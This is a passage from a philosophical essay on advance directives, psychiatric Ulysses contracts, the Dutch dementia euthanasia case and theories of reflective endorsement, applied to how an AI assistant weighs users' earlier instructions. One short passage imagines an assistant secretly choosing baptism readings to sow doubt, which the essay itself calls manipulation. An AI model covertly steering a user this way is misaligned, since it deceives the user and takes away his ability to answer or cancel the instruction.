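Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, challenges Dworkin more directly by disputing his assumptions that patients like Margo can no longer form critical interests and have lost the capacity for autonomy. Hawkins, in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, draws on this work to describe a patient who has lost much of her memory and no longer thinks of her life as a whole, but still cares deeply about certain things. Her caring is more than a liking for pleasant experiences. If such a patient still has values, her doctors can't treat her present wishes as mere cravings that a serious earlier decision outranks.

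Jaworska sets a lower standard than Dworkin does, but Ana, Daniel and Ruth meet both. All three can say what they value and why. Nothing in this debate supports overruling them the way Dworkin would overrule Margo.

### Dementia as a transformative experience

*Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives* (Walsh, 2020) applies Paul's account of transformative experience to the same problem. The central example is a real patient, Mrs Black, who was 85 and could no longer recall her relatives' names or faces. Walsh reports that the nurses found Mrs Black exceptionally happy. She had earlier said that she would not want life-prolonging treatment in that condition. She then developed a serious infection.

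Walsh argues that Mrs Black's directive should not settle the matter, especially when following it would lead to her death. Dementia, Walsh says, changes both how a person experiences her life and what she prefers. Mrs Black could not have known beforehand what living with dementia would be like, so her new preference for treatment was legitimate and deserved weight. Walsh adds that this fits current practice, since clinicians are very reluctant to follow directives that would harm a contented patient.

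The step from "transformative" to "legitimate" needs more support, because a preference doesn't gain authority merely by coming from a transformation, as Paul's own lobotomy example suggests. *Advance Directives and Transformative Experience* (2020), a reply to Walsh, disputes his use of both Dworkin and Paul. It also considers what his proposal would mean for people who now face the prospect of dementia. Some of them would lose the assurance that anyone will carry out their plans. Still, Walsh is right that Mrs Black's ignorance weakens her directive, to the extent that the directive rested on a guess about what her life would be like.

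In *Whose Preferences?*, a reply in the same journal, Paul finds Walsh's analysis plausible but doesn't conclude that the later preferences take priority. The earlier Mrs Black refuses treatment and the later one wants it. Paul thinks they share no higher-order preference, meaning a preference about which preferences to follow, that could resolve the conflict. Nor is there any fact about what Mrs Black prefers apart from a particular time. People often write directives as a gift to their families, to spare them from guessing. Paul argues that transformation undermines the gift, because relatives can't rely on the document to tell them what the patient now prefers, and that they shouldn't blame themselves for failing to reconcile the two sets of wishes.

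Paul's argument shows that a directive can't predict what the patient will want. Dworkin, however, defends a directive as a decision, which can have authority even when everyone knows that the patient now wants something else. He explicitly rejects the idea that a past decision is only evidence of present wishes. Paul's argument leaves open whether a directive can have this authority.

Unlike Mrs Black, Daniel can still compare his old outlook with his new one, and the two may share a higher-order preference. Suppose Daniel the atheist wanted to believe in God only if God exists, and Daniel the Christian wants the same. Hearing the best case against Christianity would then serve both his earlier self and his present one. If he now thinks that faith shouldn't depend on arguments, the two no longer share that preference, and they conflict as much as Mrs Black's earlier and later selves do.

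### The Dutch euthanasia case

Since 2002, Dutch law has let doctors act on a written request for euthanasia from a patient who can no longer express their will. In 2016, a doctor in The Hague did so for a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease, and five bodies later judged the case. *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands* (Buijsen, 2022) describes it in detail.

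The woman's mother had spent many years in a nursing home with dementia, and she dreaded the same fate. Soon after her own diagnosis, she wrote that she wanted euthanasia while she was "still somewhat competent" and could no longer live at home with her husband. In January 2015 she changed this to "when I consider the time right", and added that it should happen at her request. She never made that request. After she moved into a nursing home, the doctor asked her several times whether she wanted to die, and she answered that it wasn't bad enough yet.

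With the family's knowledge, the doctor put a sedative in the woman's coffee. The woman drew back when the doctor inserted the drip, then woke and tried to sit up during the injection. Her relatives held her down while the doctor finished. The doctor later said she would have gone ahead even if the woman had said no, because such statements had lost their significance due to her dementia.

| Body | Decision |
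|---|---|
| Euthanasia review committee | The doctor broke the rules. The two versions of the directive conflicted, and she should have stopped when the patient resisted. |
| Regional disciplinary board | It reprimanded her. The directive was ambiguous, and she had not tried to discuss the plan with the patient. |
| Central disciplinary board | It reduced the reprimand to a warning. |
| District Court of The Hague | She had acted with due care, and had no duty to ask so ill a patient whether she still wanted to die. |
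| Supreme Court, April 2020 | It upheld the District Court's judgment and quashed the disciplinary decision. |

The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) set out when a doctor may act on such a document. The patient must have specifically asked for euthanasia if advanced dementia left her unable to express her will. The doctor can interpret her request in light of other circumstances, not only its literal wording. The patient must be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement, and the doctor has reason to consult two independent colleagues instead of the usual one. Even then, the doctor can't proceed if the patient's words or behaviour show that her condition isn't the one she had in mind.

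The ruling settled that unclear wording doesn't automatically void a directive, and that a patient who can no longer form a will of her own doesn't automatically cancel her request by what she says. The review committees then changed their guidance to give doctors more room for interpretation (DutchNews.nl, 2020). But doctors remain free to refuse, and few act on such documents. Buijsen counts 947 reported cases of euthanasia involving dementia from 2012 to 2019, of which 14 relied on a written directive.

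Buijsen criticises the Supreme Court for never mentioning fundamental rights, such as the right to life. Nobody found out why the woman added the words about her own choice to her directive. The District Court reasoned that the directive would be pointless if she had to pick the moment herself. That is a fair argument about directives in general, but it is weaker in the case of a woman who had rewritten hers to say she would pick the moment, and who kept answering "not yet".

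Even this permissive ruling would not allow euthanasia for someone as happy as Margo, who isn't suffering unbearably. Dutch law lets doctors follow the earlier decision only when the patient can no longer decide and her present condition also supports it.

The case also shows how much depends on the wording of the trigger. The woman's trigger depended on a judgment that she would later be unable to make. Daniel told his assistant to argue with him if he ever *considered* converting, and he stopped considering it eight months ago. Perhaps he would have wanted the argument before baptism too, or perhaps he wanted help only while he was undecided. The assistant can't tell which from the instruction, but it can ask Daniel.

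### How a psychiatric self-binding directive works

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens' song, which lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs to be released. In a Ulysses contract, a person likewise asks others to hold them to an earlier decision even if they later object. Psychiatrists call this a self-binding directive and discuss it mainly for bipolar disorder and psychosis.

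Compulsory treatment usually requires a risk of serious harm. By the time a manic patient meets that standard, Ruhr University Bochum (2023) explains, she may already have done social and financial damage that she will regret. A self-binding directive lets her agree beforehand to earlier treatment. Van Melle (2023) and four co-authors interviewed Dutch patients and professionals with experience of such directives. In outline, the procedure is as follows:

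1. **Writing.** While she is well, the patient writes the directive with her psychiatrist, and often with a relative. She describes her early warning signs and says which treatments she accepts. A psychiatrist checks that she has the capacity to make these decisions.
2. **Trigger.** Somebody notices the signs she listed. One directive in the study called for immediate admission and medication if the patient became manic or stopped taking her medicine.
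3. **Confirmation.** Clinicians assess whether the conditions she described have arrived. In the Netherlands, a court must also authorise compulsory care.
4. **Revocation.** She can rewrite or cancel the directive while she is well. A refusal during an episode doesn't cancel it if she lacks capacity by then, since overriding that refusal is what she asked for.

The last step depends on which model a country adopts. Some writers would let clinicians apply a directive even while the patient still has capacity. *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 50 articles for and against the practice. According to King's College London's *A systematic review of the reasons behind self-binding directives*, the researchers want pilot projects that use the capacity-sensitive model, with independent review and help for patients writing their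 directives.

It can be hard to tell when a directive should take effect. One patient's directive allowed for "a bit of excitement", but she said she found it hard to tell when excitement became the start of mania. Another patient's sister warned the clinic that the patient was getting ill. Staff replied that they had seen her the day before and nothing was wrong, but within weeks it was clear that the sister had been right. Directives also go missing. One ward learned only a week after a patient's admission that her directive asked for medication to start immediately.

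### Do patients want them, and do they help?

Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a survey of people on the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK. Of 565 respondents who explained their views, 463 (82%) endorsed such directives, 37 (7%) were ambivalent and 65 (12%) rejected them. Of those who endorsed them, 89% gave as their main reason that illness distorts their thinking. Many described a distinct shift, and some said they become a different person.

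Those who rejected the idea often worried about practical problems, such as a document going out of date. But 26 of the 65 said their thinking when unwell could be valid too. One described being happy and productive during mania, and making progress in life that would be impossible in hospital. Another wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". Someone else feared being committed to a directive forever because of a controlling family.

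The 82% is probably too high. It covers only the 565 people who explained their answer, and people with mixed feelings were much less likely to do so. Of all 932 respondents with bipolar disorder, 77% were in favour. Only 5.6% of those on the mailing list completed the survey or its version for carers, and people already interested in planning ahead were probably more likely to take part. The question also began by saying that some people think self-binding is a good idea. Even so, a third of the 565 had experienced compulsory detention, so they knew what self-binding could involve.

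No comparable trial has tested self-binding itself. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) provides the nearest evidence, from a French trial of 394 people with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder who had all been hospitalised against their will in the previous year. The researchers chose half of them at random and offered them a directive form and help from a peer worker, someone who has had mental illness and has trained to support others. The directives recorded preferences, warning signs and ways of coping, but included no request for doctors to override a later refusal.

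Over the next year, 27.0% of that group had a compulsory admission, compared with 39.9% of the control group. The overall admission rate did not differ significantly between the groups. The result is encouraging, although everyone involved knew who was in which group.

It is less clear that the documents themselves made the difference. Only 107 of the 196 people offered help completed a directive, and only 29 used one in a crisis. Yet the gap between the groups amounts to about 25 fewer people with compulsory admissions. For use in a crisis to explain that gap, nearly every directive used would have had to prevent a compulsory admission, which seems unlikely. Much of the benefit probably came from planning and talking with the peer worker. A policy expert in the Netherlands similarly told Van Melle's team that merely having a directive had calmed some patients enough for them to continue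 treatment voluntarily.

### The law in the Netherlands and in England and Wales

The Netherlands has recognised self-binding directives in law since 2008 and revised its rules in 2020, but few patients have one. A nurse practitioner told van Melle's team about a case in which everyone, including the court, agreed that treatment had to start at once, but authorisation took longer than the intended three days. Patients can become seriously ill within days, so delays in this safeguard can defeat the directive's purpose. *Choosing to limit choice* (2012) had warned that too many detailed rules would undermine patients' control over their care.

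England and Wales have chosen a weaker measure. The Mental Health Act 2025 received Royal Assent on 18 December 2025, as the Royal College of Psychiatrists reported in *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026). It introduces the advance choice document, a written statement of a patient's "decisions, wishes or feelings" about future care. Health bodies will have a duty to help patients make one, according to Irwin Mitchell's *What should we look out for with the new Mental Health Act 2025*. The document informs clinicians but creates no Dutch-style power to treat patients based on their earlier consent. The old rules still apply, and Camden Council expects no substantial changes before 2027, according to its *Guidance and resources about the Mental Health Act 2025*.

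An English court has also considered a directive signed before a change of religion. In *HE v A Hospital NHS Trust* (2003), a young woman raised as a Muslim had become a Jehovah's Witness and signed a directive refusing blood. She later became engaged to a Muslim man and promised to return to Islam. When she fell gravely ill and could not speak for herself, her father asked the court to permit a transfusion. The judge held that a refusal based on her faith could not outlast that faith. He added that she had not needed to revoke the directive in writing, and that nobody can make such a directive irrevocable.

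Daniel's case is easier than hers in one respect, because he can still speak for himself. If abandoning a religion can cancel a refusal of life-saving treatment, becoming a Christian can surely cancel an instruction about a debate.

### Parfit's Russian nobleman

Parfit's young Russian socialist, unlike a psychiatric patient, is competent throughout. In the full version of the story, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he intends to give his future estates to the peasants. He signs a document that will transfer the land automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise to refuse consent, whatever he says when he is older.

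If he asks her at 45 to revoke the document, she may feel that he can't release her from her promise, because the young idealist she made it to no longer exists.

Her loyalty is easy to understand, but the argument from identity contradicts itself. If the landowner is a different person from the young socialist, then the socialist gave away another man's land, and the document has no authority. Yet the argument relies on that same difference to explain why the promise still binds her. Dworkin saw a similar danger to his own theory, and accepted that he would have to abandon much of it if the person with dementia were not the person who had signed the directive.

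A better defence of the wife, which doesn't depend on identity, is that the young man gave other people a stake in his decision. The peasants have been counting on the land, and his wife has given her word. People often bind themselves this way, for instance by putting money into a trust they can't dissolve. Daniel's instruction gave nobody else a stake. If he had promised his daughter that he would hear her objections before any baptism, he would owe her that conversation just as much after becoming a Christian.

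The story also draws sympathy to the earlier self because most readers admire the socialist and expect wealth to corrupt him. Suppose instead that a young heir who despises the poor makes his wife promise never to let him give anything away, and by 45 he has become generous. Few people would want her to hold him to the promise. Our sympathy depends on which values we prefer, and an assistant shouldn't decide between Daniel's atheism and his Christianity on that basis.

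### When an instruction to an assistant should carry weight

Psychiatric self-binding has several justifications that Daniel's instruction lacks. The patient has usually been ill before and knows how her thinking changes. When she is well again, she generally agrees with what she wrote. Clinicians confirm that she has lost capacity before anyone overrides her. Daniel foresaw changing his mind as a competent adult, and he had never been a Christian before. He may never return to his old view, so the assistant can't count on his later approval.

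| | Psychiatric directive | Daniel's instruction | Ruth's retirement plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the person foresee this change? | Usually, from earlier episodes | Yes | No, she planned for two people |
| Can she or he decide now? | No, and clinicians confirm it | Yes, as far as anyone can tell | Yes, though grief may affect her concentration |
| What should others do? | Treat her despite her refusal | Argue with him | Hold her to the plan |
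| When does it lapse? | When she cancels it while well | He never said | At retirement |

Competent people do sometimes bind themselves, though. British gamblers can use GAMSTOP to block themselves from licensed online betting for a fixed period of at least six months, and they can't cancel it early. Most people see this as a sensible way to deal with temptation. The block covers one activity, it ends, and the gambler chose it. An instruction to an assistant deserves weight to the extent that it shares these features.

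A Ulysses contract with an assistant should be explicit, meaning that the user must have decided to bind herself and not just once expressed a strong opinion. It should also specify which requests it covers and what the assistant should do about them. "Wait three days before sending more than $5,000" is specific, while "don't let me do anything stupid" leaves the assistant to decide what is stupid.

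The user should have **foreseen this kind of change**. Ruth's instruction doesn't meet this condition, because she asked the assistant to hold her to the plan in case she was tempted to spend, not in case her husband died. Similarly, under the Mental Capacity Act, an advance refusal of treatment doesn't apply if circumstances have arisen that the person didn't anticipate and that would have affected the decision. The assistant can remind Ruth why she made the plan, but she gave it no instruction for her current situation.

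The instruction should have a time limit, because the person who wrote it will keep changing. Without one, his earlier preferences would always override his later ones. If the instruction Daniel wrote as an atheist could bind him indefinitely, he could now write a new one telling the assistant to argue against his ever leaving the Church, and that would bind him just as firmly if he lost his faith at sixty.

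Finally, it should be **revocable after a delay** that the user chose in advance. Without the delay it would be only a reminder, but if she could never cancel it, her earlier self would control her. Suppose that before her retreat, Ana told the assistant to wait fourteen days before making any large gift over the next two months, and to wait just as long before letting her cancel this rule. Five days after coming home, she asks for the $40,000 transfer. The assistant reminds her of the rule and sends the money 19 days after her return if she still wants to give it, so the rule delays the gift but leaves the decision to her present self.

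Such a delay is also much milder than detention in hospital. It binds only the assistant, so Ana can still go to her bank. If the assistant controls her only access to the money, she needs another way to reach it in an emergency.

Psychiatric directives suggest two practical improvements. First, a user with bipolar disorder who worries about her spending would do better to choose a trigger that anyone can check, such as the size of a payment, and apply it whether she is well or ill. The assistant would then not have to judge from her messages alone whether she is manic, which is hard to confirm even for clinicians who saw her the day before. Second, the assistant could ask, when it saves the instruction, how strictly she wants it to apply. Sehgal and colleagues asked dialysis patients that question about their medical directives in 1992. About 39% wanted to allow no leeway and 31% complete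 leeway, so a guess would often be wrong.

### When it becomes a means of control

Ulysses contracts can also trap people. A husband might persuade his wife to tell her assistant to talk her out of leaving him, whatever she says later. The instruction is explicit and specific, and it covers exactly the change that occurs. It still deserves no weight, because it reflects his wishes rather than hers. A strict religious group could ask its members to record similar instructions against leaving. The survey respondent with the controlling family feared something like this.

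An assistant will seldom know who else was present when a user wrote an instruction, but it can look at what the instruction would do. An instruction that cuts the user off from money, information or other people is suspect whoever wrote it, and so is one that covers a whole part of her life, such as her religion or whom she may love. Unlike a rule about gifts over $5,000, a rule against changing her religion limits her freedom to become a different person while it is in force.

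Secrecy would also turn a reasonable instruction into manipulation. Suppose the assistant agreed to help Daniel choose readings for his baptism and then secretly picked ones that would raise doubts. It would be following his old instruction exactly. But Daniel wouldn't know that it was arguing with him or acting on that instruction, so he couldn't answer the argument or cancel the instruction.

His instruction carries some weight because it is explicit, fairly specific, and about this very change. He set no time limit and didn't say how to cancel it, but these gaps matter less than they would if he had asked the assistant to obstruct him, because he asked for so little. The instruction justifies telling him that it exists and offering him the argument once. If he says no, he has cancelled his own request as a competent adult, and he set no waiting period for the assistant to observe.

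### Recorded instructions and guesses from old chats

Ana left no instruction, so her assistant can only infer from old conversations that she would have disliked the gift. The inference is probably correct, but it doesn't have the authority of a decision Ana made herself.

Dworkin argues that respecting a person's past autonomy requires an actual decision that he made with his present circumstances in mind. A family may be right that an active, athletic man would not have wanted to live in his present condition, but that is not a decision he made. Autonomy lets people build their own lives rather than having others build the ones that seem most in character for them. Dworkin allows guesses like the family's a role in judging what is good for a patient who can't decide. Ana can decide, so such guesses don't have even that role in her case.

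A practical reason also supports the distinction. If an assistant treated old conversations as binding, Ana would have unknowingly made a commitment every time she talked about her budget. A sensible user would then stop thinking aloud. The conversations are also a poor sample of her values, since she discussed her pension at length and may never have mentioned that she was lonely.

Old messages can still help an assistant interpret an instruction that the user did give. The Dutch Supreme Court allowed doctors to read a directive in light of the patient's other statements, and Daniel's assistant could do the same. If he wrote his instruction as a joke at the end of a long argument about miracles, the assistant could tell from the messages around it. If he had explained over several weeks that he feared converting out of loneliness after his divorce, the assistant would know what worried him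 and could ask about the loneliness, which he might find more useful than another argument about whether God exists.

In Ana's case, the assistant can best use the old conversations as information. It can tell her that in March she wanted six months' expenses in savings before taking any risk with her job, and that the gift would leave her with two months' worth. She may have forgotten the figure, or she may no longer care about it. Either way, she can take it into account without being bound by it.

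## The case for following what the user would endorse on reflection

Suppose Ana hears that the gift would leave her with enough money for two months' expenses and still wants to make it. Her assistant could then ask whether she is glad to have that wish, and whether she would stand by it after a few quiet weeks with all the facts in front of her. Under the third answer, the assistant serves whichever preferences would survive this kind of questioning. This is attractive because it seems to side with neither the old Ana nor the new one. It is also familiar, since anyone who sleeps on an angry email and deletes it in the morning has corrected a preference by reflecting on it.

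### Wanting to want something

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of what it means to endorse a desire. In a 1971 paper, quoted in teaching notes from Pomona College, he argued that people seem to be unusual in forming "second-order desires". A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke a cigarette. A second-order desire is about a first-order one, such as a smoker's wish that she had no craving. If she smokes anyway, she acts on a desire she would rather not have.

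Ana's wish to give money has a stronger claim to be followed than the smoker's craving, provided she is glad to be someone who wants to give. But her gladness is one more desire, and it isn't obvious why it should be decisive. She could doubt it too, and then doubt those doubts. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon observes that Frankfurt addressed this problem in later articles, where having the will one wants depends on identifying wholeheartedly with some of one's higher-order desires and not with others.

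Ana is wholehearted five days after the retreat. She was probably just as wholehearted last year, when she was saving carefully and approved of herself for it. So wholeheartedness can show that a desire is really hers at the time, but not that it is well informed or will last.

### The fully informed adviser

In 1986, Peter Railton proposed an ideal-adviser theory, in which what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of her, free from errors of reasoning, would want her actual self to want. This can differ from what the informed version would want for herself. A fully informed Ruth would not need an accountant, because she would already know what the house will cost to run, but she would want the actual Ruth, who doesn't know, to see one.

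Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) develops a related account, on which you have reason to do what a fully rational version of you would want you to do in your actual situation. Being fully rational involves having the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and revising your desires until they fit together well. Smith thinks that all fully rational people would end up with the same desires about what to do in a given situation. If that were right, the old Daniel and the new one would agree once both reasoned well enough. The history of argument about religion gives Smith's claim little support.

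The case for consulting informed desires is easiest to see in small examples. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible, and a person who would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no desire to. In both cases, what the person wants differs from what would benefit them, and more information would make the two match.

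David Enoch objects that improving someone's desires before following them makes sense only if there is already a right answer for the desires to match. We replace a watch's battery because we want the watch to show the real time. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and there would be no point in replacing the battery. Similarly, if Ana's desires make things good for her, there seems to be no point in improving them first.

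Sobel replies by comparing informed desires to a careful ice cream tasting. The testers clean the taster's palate between flavours and vary the order so that she reacts to the ice cream and not to the toothpaste she used earlier. They can do this without believing that she has a correct favourite apart from what she likes. This seems a good answer, and it suits an assistant, which can tell Ana how the gift would affect her finances, so that she decides about the actual gift, without taking a view on how much she should care about money.

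### Could anyone be that well informed?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, accepts the reason for consulting informed desires but calls the full theory unworkable. An adviser comparing Daniel's possible lives would have to know what each is like, and the writer Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, sets out how the adviser might learn this.

If the adviser hasn't lived the lives, he lacks knowledge that only experience supplies. If he lives them one after another, the earlier ones affect the later ones. A man who has spent forty years as a believer can't discover what it is like never to have believed. The adviser could forget each life before he starts the next, but then he would be judging from a different point of view each time. His verdicts might conflict, and he would need another way to choose between them.

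Connie Rosati raised a related objection in 1995. What people take from information depends on their temperament and what they already care about. The traits that would let Daniel appreciate a life of prayer might prevent him from appreciating a life of cheerful unbelief, so perhaps no single personality could appreciate both. An adviser who could would be very unlike Daniel, and he might reasonably wonder why that stranger's advice should count. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition behind this worry as the thought that we shouldn't judge how well a person's life is going by ends completely alien to her own.

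Gwern answers that Sobel's argument assumes an adviser who never makes mistakes. No method of judging lives meets that standard, and people manage to compare lives anyway. Stephen Campbell, in a reply that Gwern collects, requires only that the ranking be accurate, not perfectly precise. A reader of Gwern's post adds that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others another, the two lives may not be comparable.

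Given these replies, the theory can still serve as a rough guide. Almost any informed version of Ana would tell her not to give $40,000 to a fraud. But they also mean that informed versions of Daniel might disagree about baptism, which is the sort of case where an assistant would most want an answer.

### Two Daniels who have both reflected

The objections so far concern one person trying to judge several lives. A transformative experience also raises the question of who does the reflecting. People examine a value by checking whether it fits with others they hold fixed, so the outcome depends on the values they start with. Imagine that the Daniel of two years ago and the Daniel of today each spend a month considering baptism, with the same books and plenty of sleep.

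They would agree on many things, such as when scholars think the gospels were written, what the church teaches, and how much of his week the parish would take up.

The Christian Daniel and the atheist Daniel would disagree about what counts as evidence. Suppose Daniel once felt, while praying, that someone was listening. The Christian Daniel thinks he was aware of God. The atheist Daniel, told in advance that this would happen to him, puts it down to loneliness and expectation. Each can explain why the other is mistaken, but his explanation relies on something the other rejects.

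Their second-order desires differ too. The atheist didn't want to want the comforts of religion, because he considered them a weakness. The Christian wishes he trusted God more. Both pass Frankfurt's test, since each approves of his own desires and would be sorry to have the other's.

Sebo and Paul, in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, discuss a similar conflict in someone who considers a career in finance to give away most of her salary. She worries that after some years as a banker, she will decide to keep more of the money for herself because she thinks she needs it. She might have learned what she needs in order to work well, or she might be rationalising the selfishness of the people around her. As a banker, she will probably believe the first explanation, while her younger self would probably believe the second.

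Full information would include whether God exists, which seems enough to decide between the two Daniels, but nobody can supply that information. To work out what a fully informed Daniel would want, an assistant would first have to decide whether Christianity is true. It would then be acting on its own view of religion, or one it had picked up in training, while describing the result as what Daniel *really* wants. That is worse than open disagreement, because Daniel can hardly argue with a better-informed version of himself, as he could with a view the assistant admitted to holding.

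The assistant could ask the present Daniel to reflect, then accept his answer. He would be reflecting with the very values that are in dispute, but the atheist Daniel would have done the same. When the two would still disagree after careful thought, reflection doesn't decide between them. The assistant then has to ask who has the authority to choose, and the best answer is still the competent person making the request.

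### When reflection does decide

Many disagreements between an earlier and a later self never get that far, because they depend on something that both selves would reject.

A false belief is the simplest case. Suppose Daniel wants to be baptised within three weeks because he thinks the church won't otherwise marry him to his fiancée in June. If the priest says there is no such rule, neither his present self nor his later self has any reason to hurry. Checking the belief is more reliable than asking Daniel to imagine that it is false. In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan argue that AI should serve people's aspirations instead of their raw preferences. They call hypothetical questions like this a genuine but partial improvement, because existing opinions can distort the answers. Daniel may say he would keep the date anyway, then happily change it once the priest tells him he can.

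A misremembered past can matter in the same way. Suppose Daniel plans to drop his oldest friends because he remembers them sneering at anyone religious. His old messages show that he did most of the sneering, and that one of them used to drive his mother to church. He might still want new friends, but his stated reason no longer holds under either his old values or his new ones. An assistant that has the messages should mention them before helping him write the farewell letters.

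The third case is **pressure**. If the fiancée's parents have threatened to stop the wedding unless Daniel is baptised, the atheist would object to giving in, and the Christian would object to an insincere baptism. Both would want to know what Daniel would choose without the threat. He may still choose baptism, since people can be under pressure to do what they already want. Or he may not much want to be baptised but care enough about the marriage to go through with it. He is then choosing under a constraint, as people often do, and the assistant can't remove the constraint by refusing to help.

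Reflection works in these cases because Daniel kept some of his standards when his values changed. He never wanted to act on mistakes or be bullied. An assistant can usually find out whether a request depends on a mistake or bullying by asking two or three questions, without having to imagine an ideal adviser.

### Reaching for values one does not yet hold

The two Daniels each had a settled set of values to reflect from. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard argues that people often change without having such a settled set. Her account is about people trying to acquire a value they don't yet fully hold.

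A student might take a class on classical music because she wants to love it. Concerts bore her now, and she can't say exactly what she is missing. Callard calls her reason for taking the class "proleptic" because it anticipates a value she will understand properly only later. Until then, she may need a smaller motive to continue, such as a good grade or a friend's company. Callard distinguishes this kind of aspiration from ambition, where a person pursues something whose value she thinks she already understands, such as wealth or fame. An aspiring person knows that her grasp of the value is incomplete, and she looks to the person she hopes to become as a better judge of it.

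Callard offers her account partly as an alternative to the idea that people choose between two lives in one momentous decision. In her view, someone becomes a parent or a music lover through years of small efforts, guided at each stage by a slightly better understanding of why parenthood or music is valuable.

*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) gives the example of Giang, who values seriousness in everything and thinks joking is a waste of time. But he would like to care a little less about seriousness and a little more about frivolity, as his friend Gail does, and he expects his preferences to drift towards hers if he sees her more often. An assistant that judged Gail's company by what Giang values today would advise him to stay at home and read, even though he also wants to change.

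Daniel may be in a similar position, since religious practice can grow before belief does. If he is praying in the hope of believing more firmly, the assistant would be wrong to make him prove that he has the faith he is trying to acquire. It can help him learn the service and find people to talk to.

Ana is harder to describe as an aspiring person. An aspiring person admits that she doesn't fully understand what she is after, whereas Ana says she has never been so sure of anything. If the assistant asked, she might instead say that she wants to become more generous but isn't certain how. In that case, giving away $40,000 is an odd place to start, because people who are still learning to value something usually begin with a smaller commitment.

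Callard's account has a weakness as a guide for an assistant, because people also aspire to bad things. A recruit to a manipulative sect may also feel that he only half understands its teaching and should trust the members who are further along. Aspiration can explain how someone can reasonably pursue a value before fully seeing its point, but it doesn't show that the value is good or that the aspirant will ever become the person they hope to be.

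### Practical identity

*Choosing to be changed* takes another approach. It argues that people facing a transformative choice should focus less on what the result will feel like and more on their existing practical identity (their values, preferences, social roles and commitments).

The paper's main example is Julia, a doctor in a small English town who is deciding whether to volunteer at a hospital in a war zone in Syria. She can't know what the work will be like or how it will change her. But she knows she values being a doctor and helping people in need, and this gives her a good reason to go. People often reason this way about smaller choices. If your friend's mother has just died, you skip the football match to keep him company, without first comparing how the two evenings would feel.

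The proposal is meant to supplement Paul's idea of choosing to discover who one will become. It also lets Julia explain her choice to the people she leaves behind. Her family may find "I'm a doctor, and they need doctors" easier to accept than "I wanted to see how it would change me".

This advice works well for Julia because her identity is settled when she makes the choice, but Daniel's has already changed in the respect that matters. According to the paper, a role gives someone reasons only if she identifies with it, so Daniel before the change and Daniel after it would look to different roles and reach different conclusions.

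Practical identity is more useful for the parts of a life that the experience did not change. Ruth is no longer a wife, but if she is a grandmother who collects two children from school every day, she can ask whether she could still do that from the new house. Ana still has colleagues who depend on her, and she may well still think of herself as someone who doesn't let people down. That wouldn't settle whether she should resign, but it would probably affect how much notice she gives.

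### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew doesn't look for values that every version of a person would endorse. He treats her as a kind of organisation whose members are her past, present and future selves. The present self is the chief executive, who decides on behalf of all of them until the next one takes over. The group relies on the present self's beliefs about the facts. But each self's utilities, or ratings of the outcomes, receive a weight, and the chief executive should choose the option with the highest weighted average:

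group utility = past weight × past utility + present weight × present utility + future weight × future utility

The weights add up to 1. In an invented example, Ana is 60% likely to keep her new values and 40% likely to return to her old ones, so her future self's rating for resigning is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 2, or 6.2.

| | Resigning | Staying |
|---|---|---|
| Past self | 2 | 8 |
| Present self | 9 | 3 |
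| Future self, on average | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| **Total with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3** | **6.76** | **4.60** |
| **Total with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3** | **4.66** | **6.10** |

Ana should resign if her present self has the largest weight, and stay if her past self does. If the future self's weight stays at 0.3, the result changes when the past self's weight passes 0.38.

With these weights, better evidence about how long Ana's new values will last would not settle whether she should resign. Resigning scores higher under the first set unless her new values are certain to fade, in which case the two options tie at 5.5. Staying scores higher under the second set unless her new values are certain to last. Persistence makes a difference only when the future self has more weight. With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, for example, Ana should resign if her new values are more than 50% likely to last.

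The method tends to favour compromises, though. Suppose six months' unpaid leave is available, and the past Ana would have rated it 6 while the present Ana rates it 8. Her future self's average is then 7.2. Leave scores 7.36 with the first set of weights and 6.76 with the second, so it beats both resigning and staying in either case. Such an option is useful because an assistant can suggest it without first deciding how much each self should count.

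Pettigrew also explains why "I'll be glad I did it" is a poor argument. In one of his cases, Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but if she waits three months, there will be no such risk. She knows that if she conceives now, she will love that child and wouldn't swap it for any other. But this is no reason to conceive now, because she could expect to be just as attached to the child she would have later. She should instead compare how she would value each life *if she were living it*. The example for Ana leaves this out by using 60% for both options. If she resigned and spent her days with people from the centre, her new values might be 80% likely to last, compared with 40% if she stayed. The future self's ratings would then rise to 7.6 for resigning and 6.0 for staying, because people tend to come to value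 the lives they choose.

Combining people's values also raises a technical problem, because the group's decision can depend on how finely someone describes the outcomes. Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*, which might be about the president or about politics in the city. Maura would rate the first kind of film 3 and the second −5, and Noni would rate them the other way round. Each is 75% confident that it will be the kind she likes, so each gives the outing an expected value of 1. Both rate staying at home 0, so they should go. But if one averages their ratings for each kind of film separately, both averages are −1, and they should stay at home. Pettigrew accepts that his method for combining the selves of one person has the same problem, though he argues that he can solve it.

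### Who sets the weights, and on what scale?

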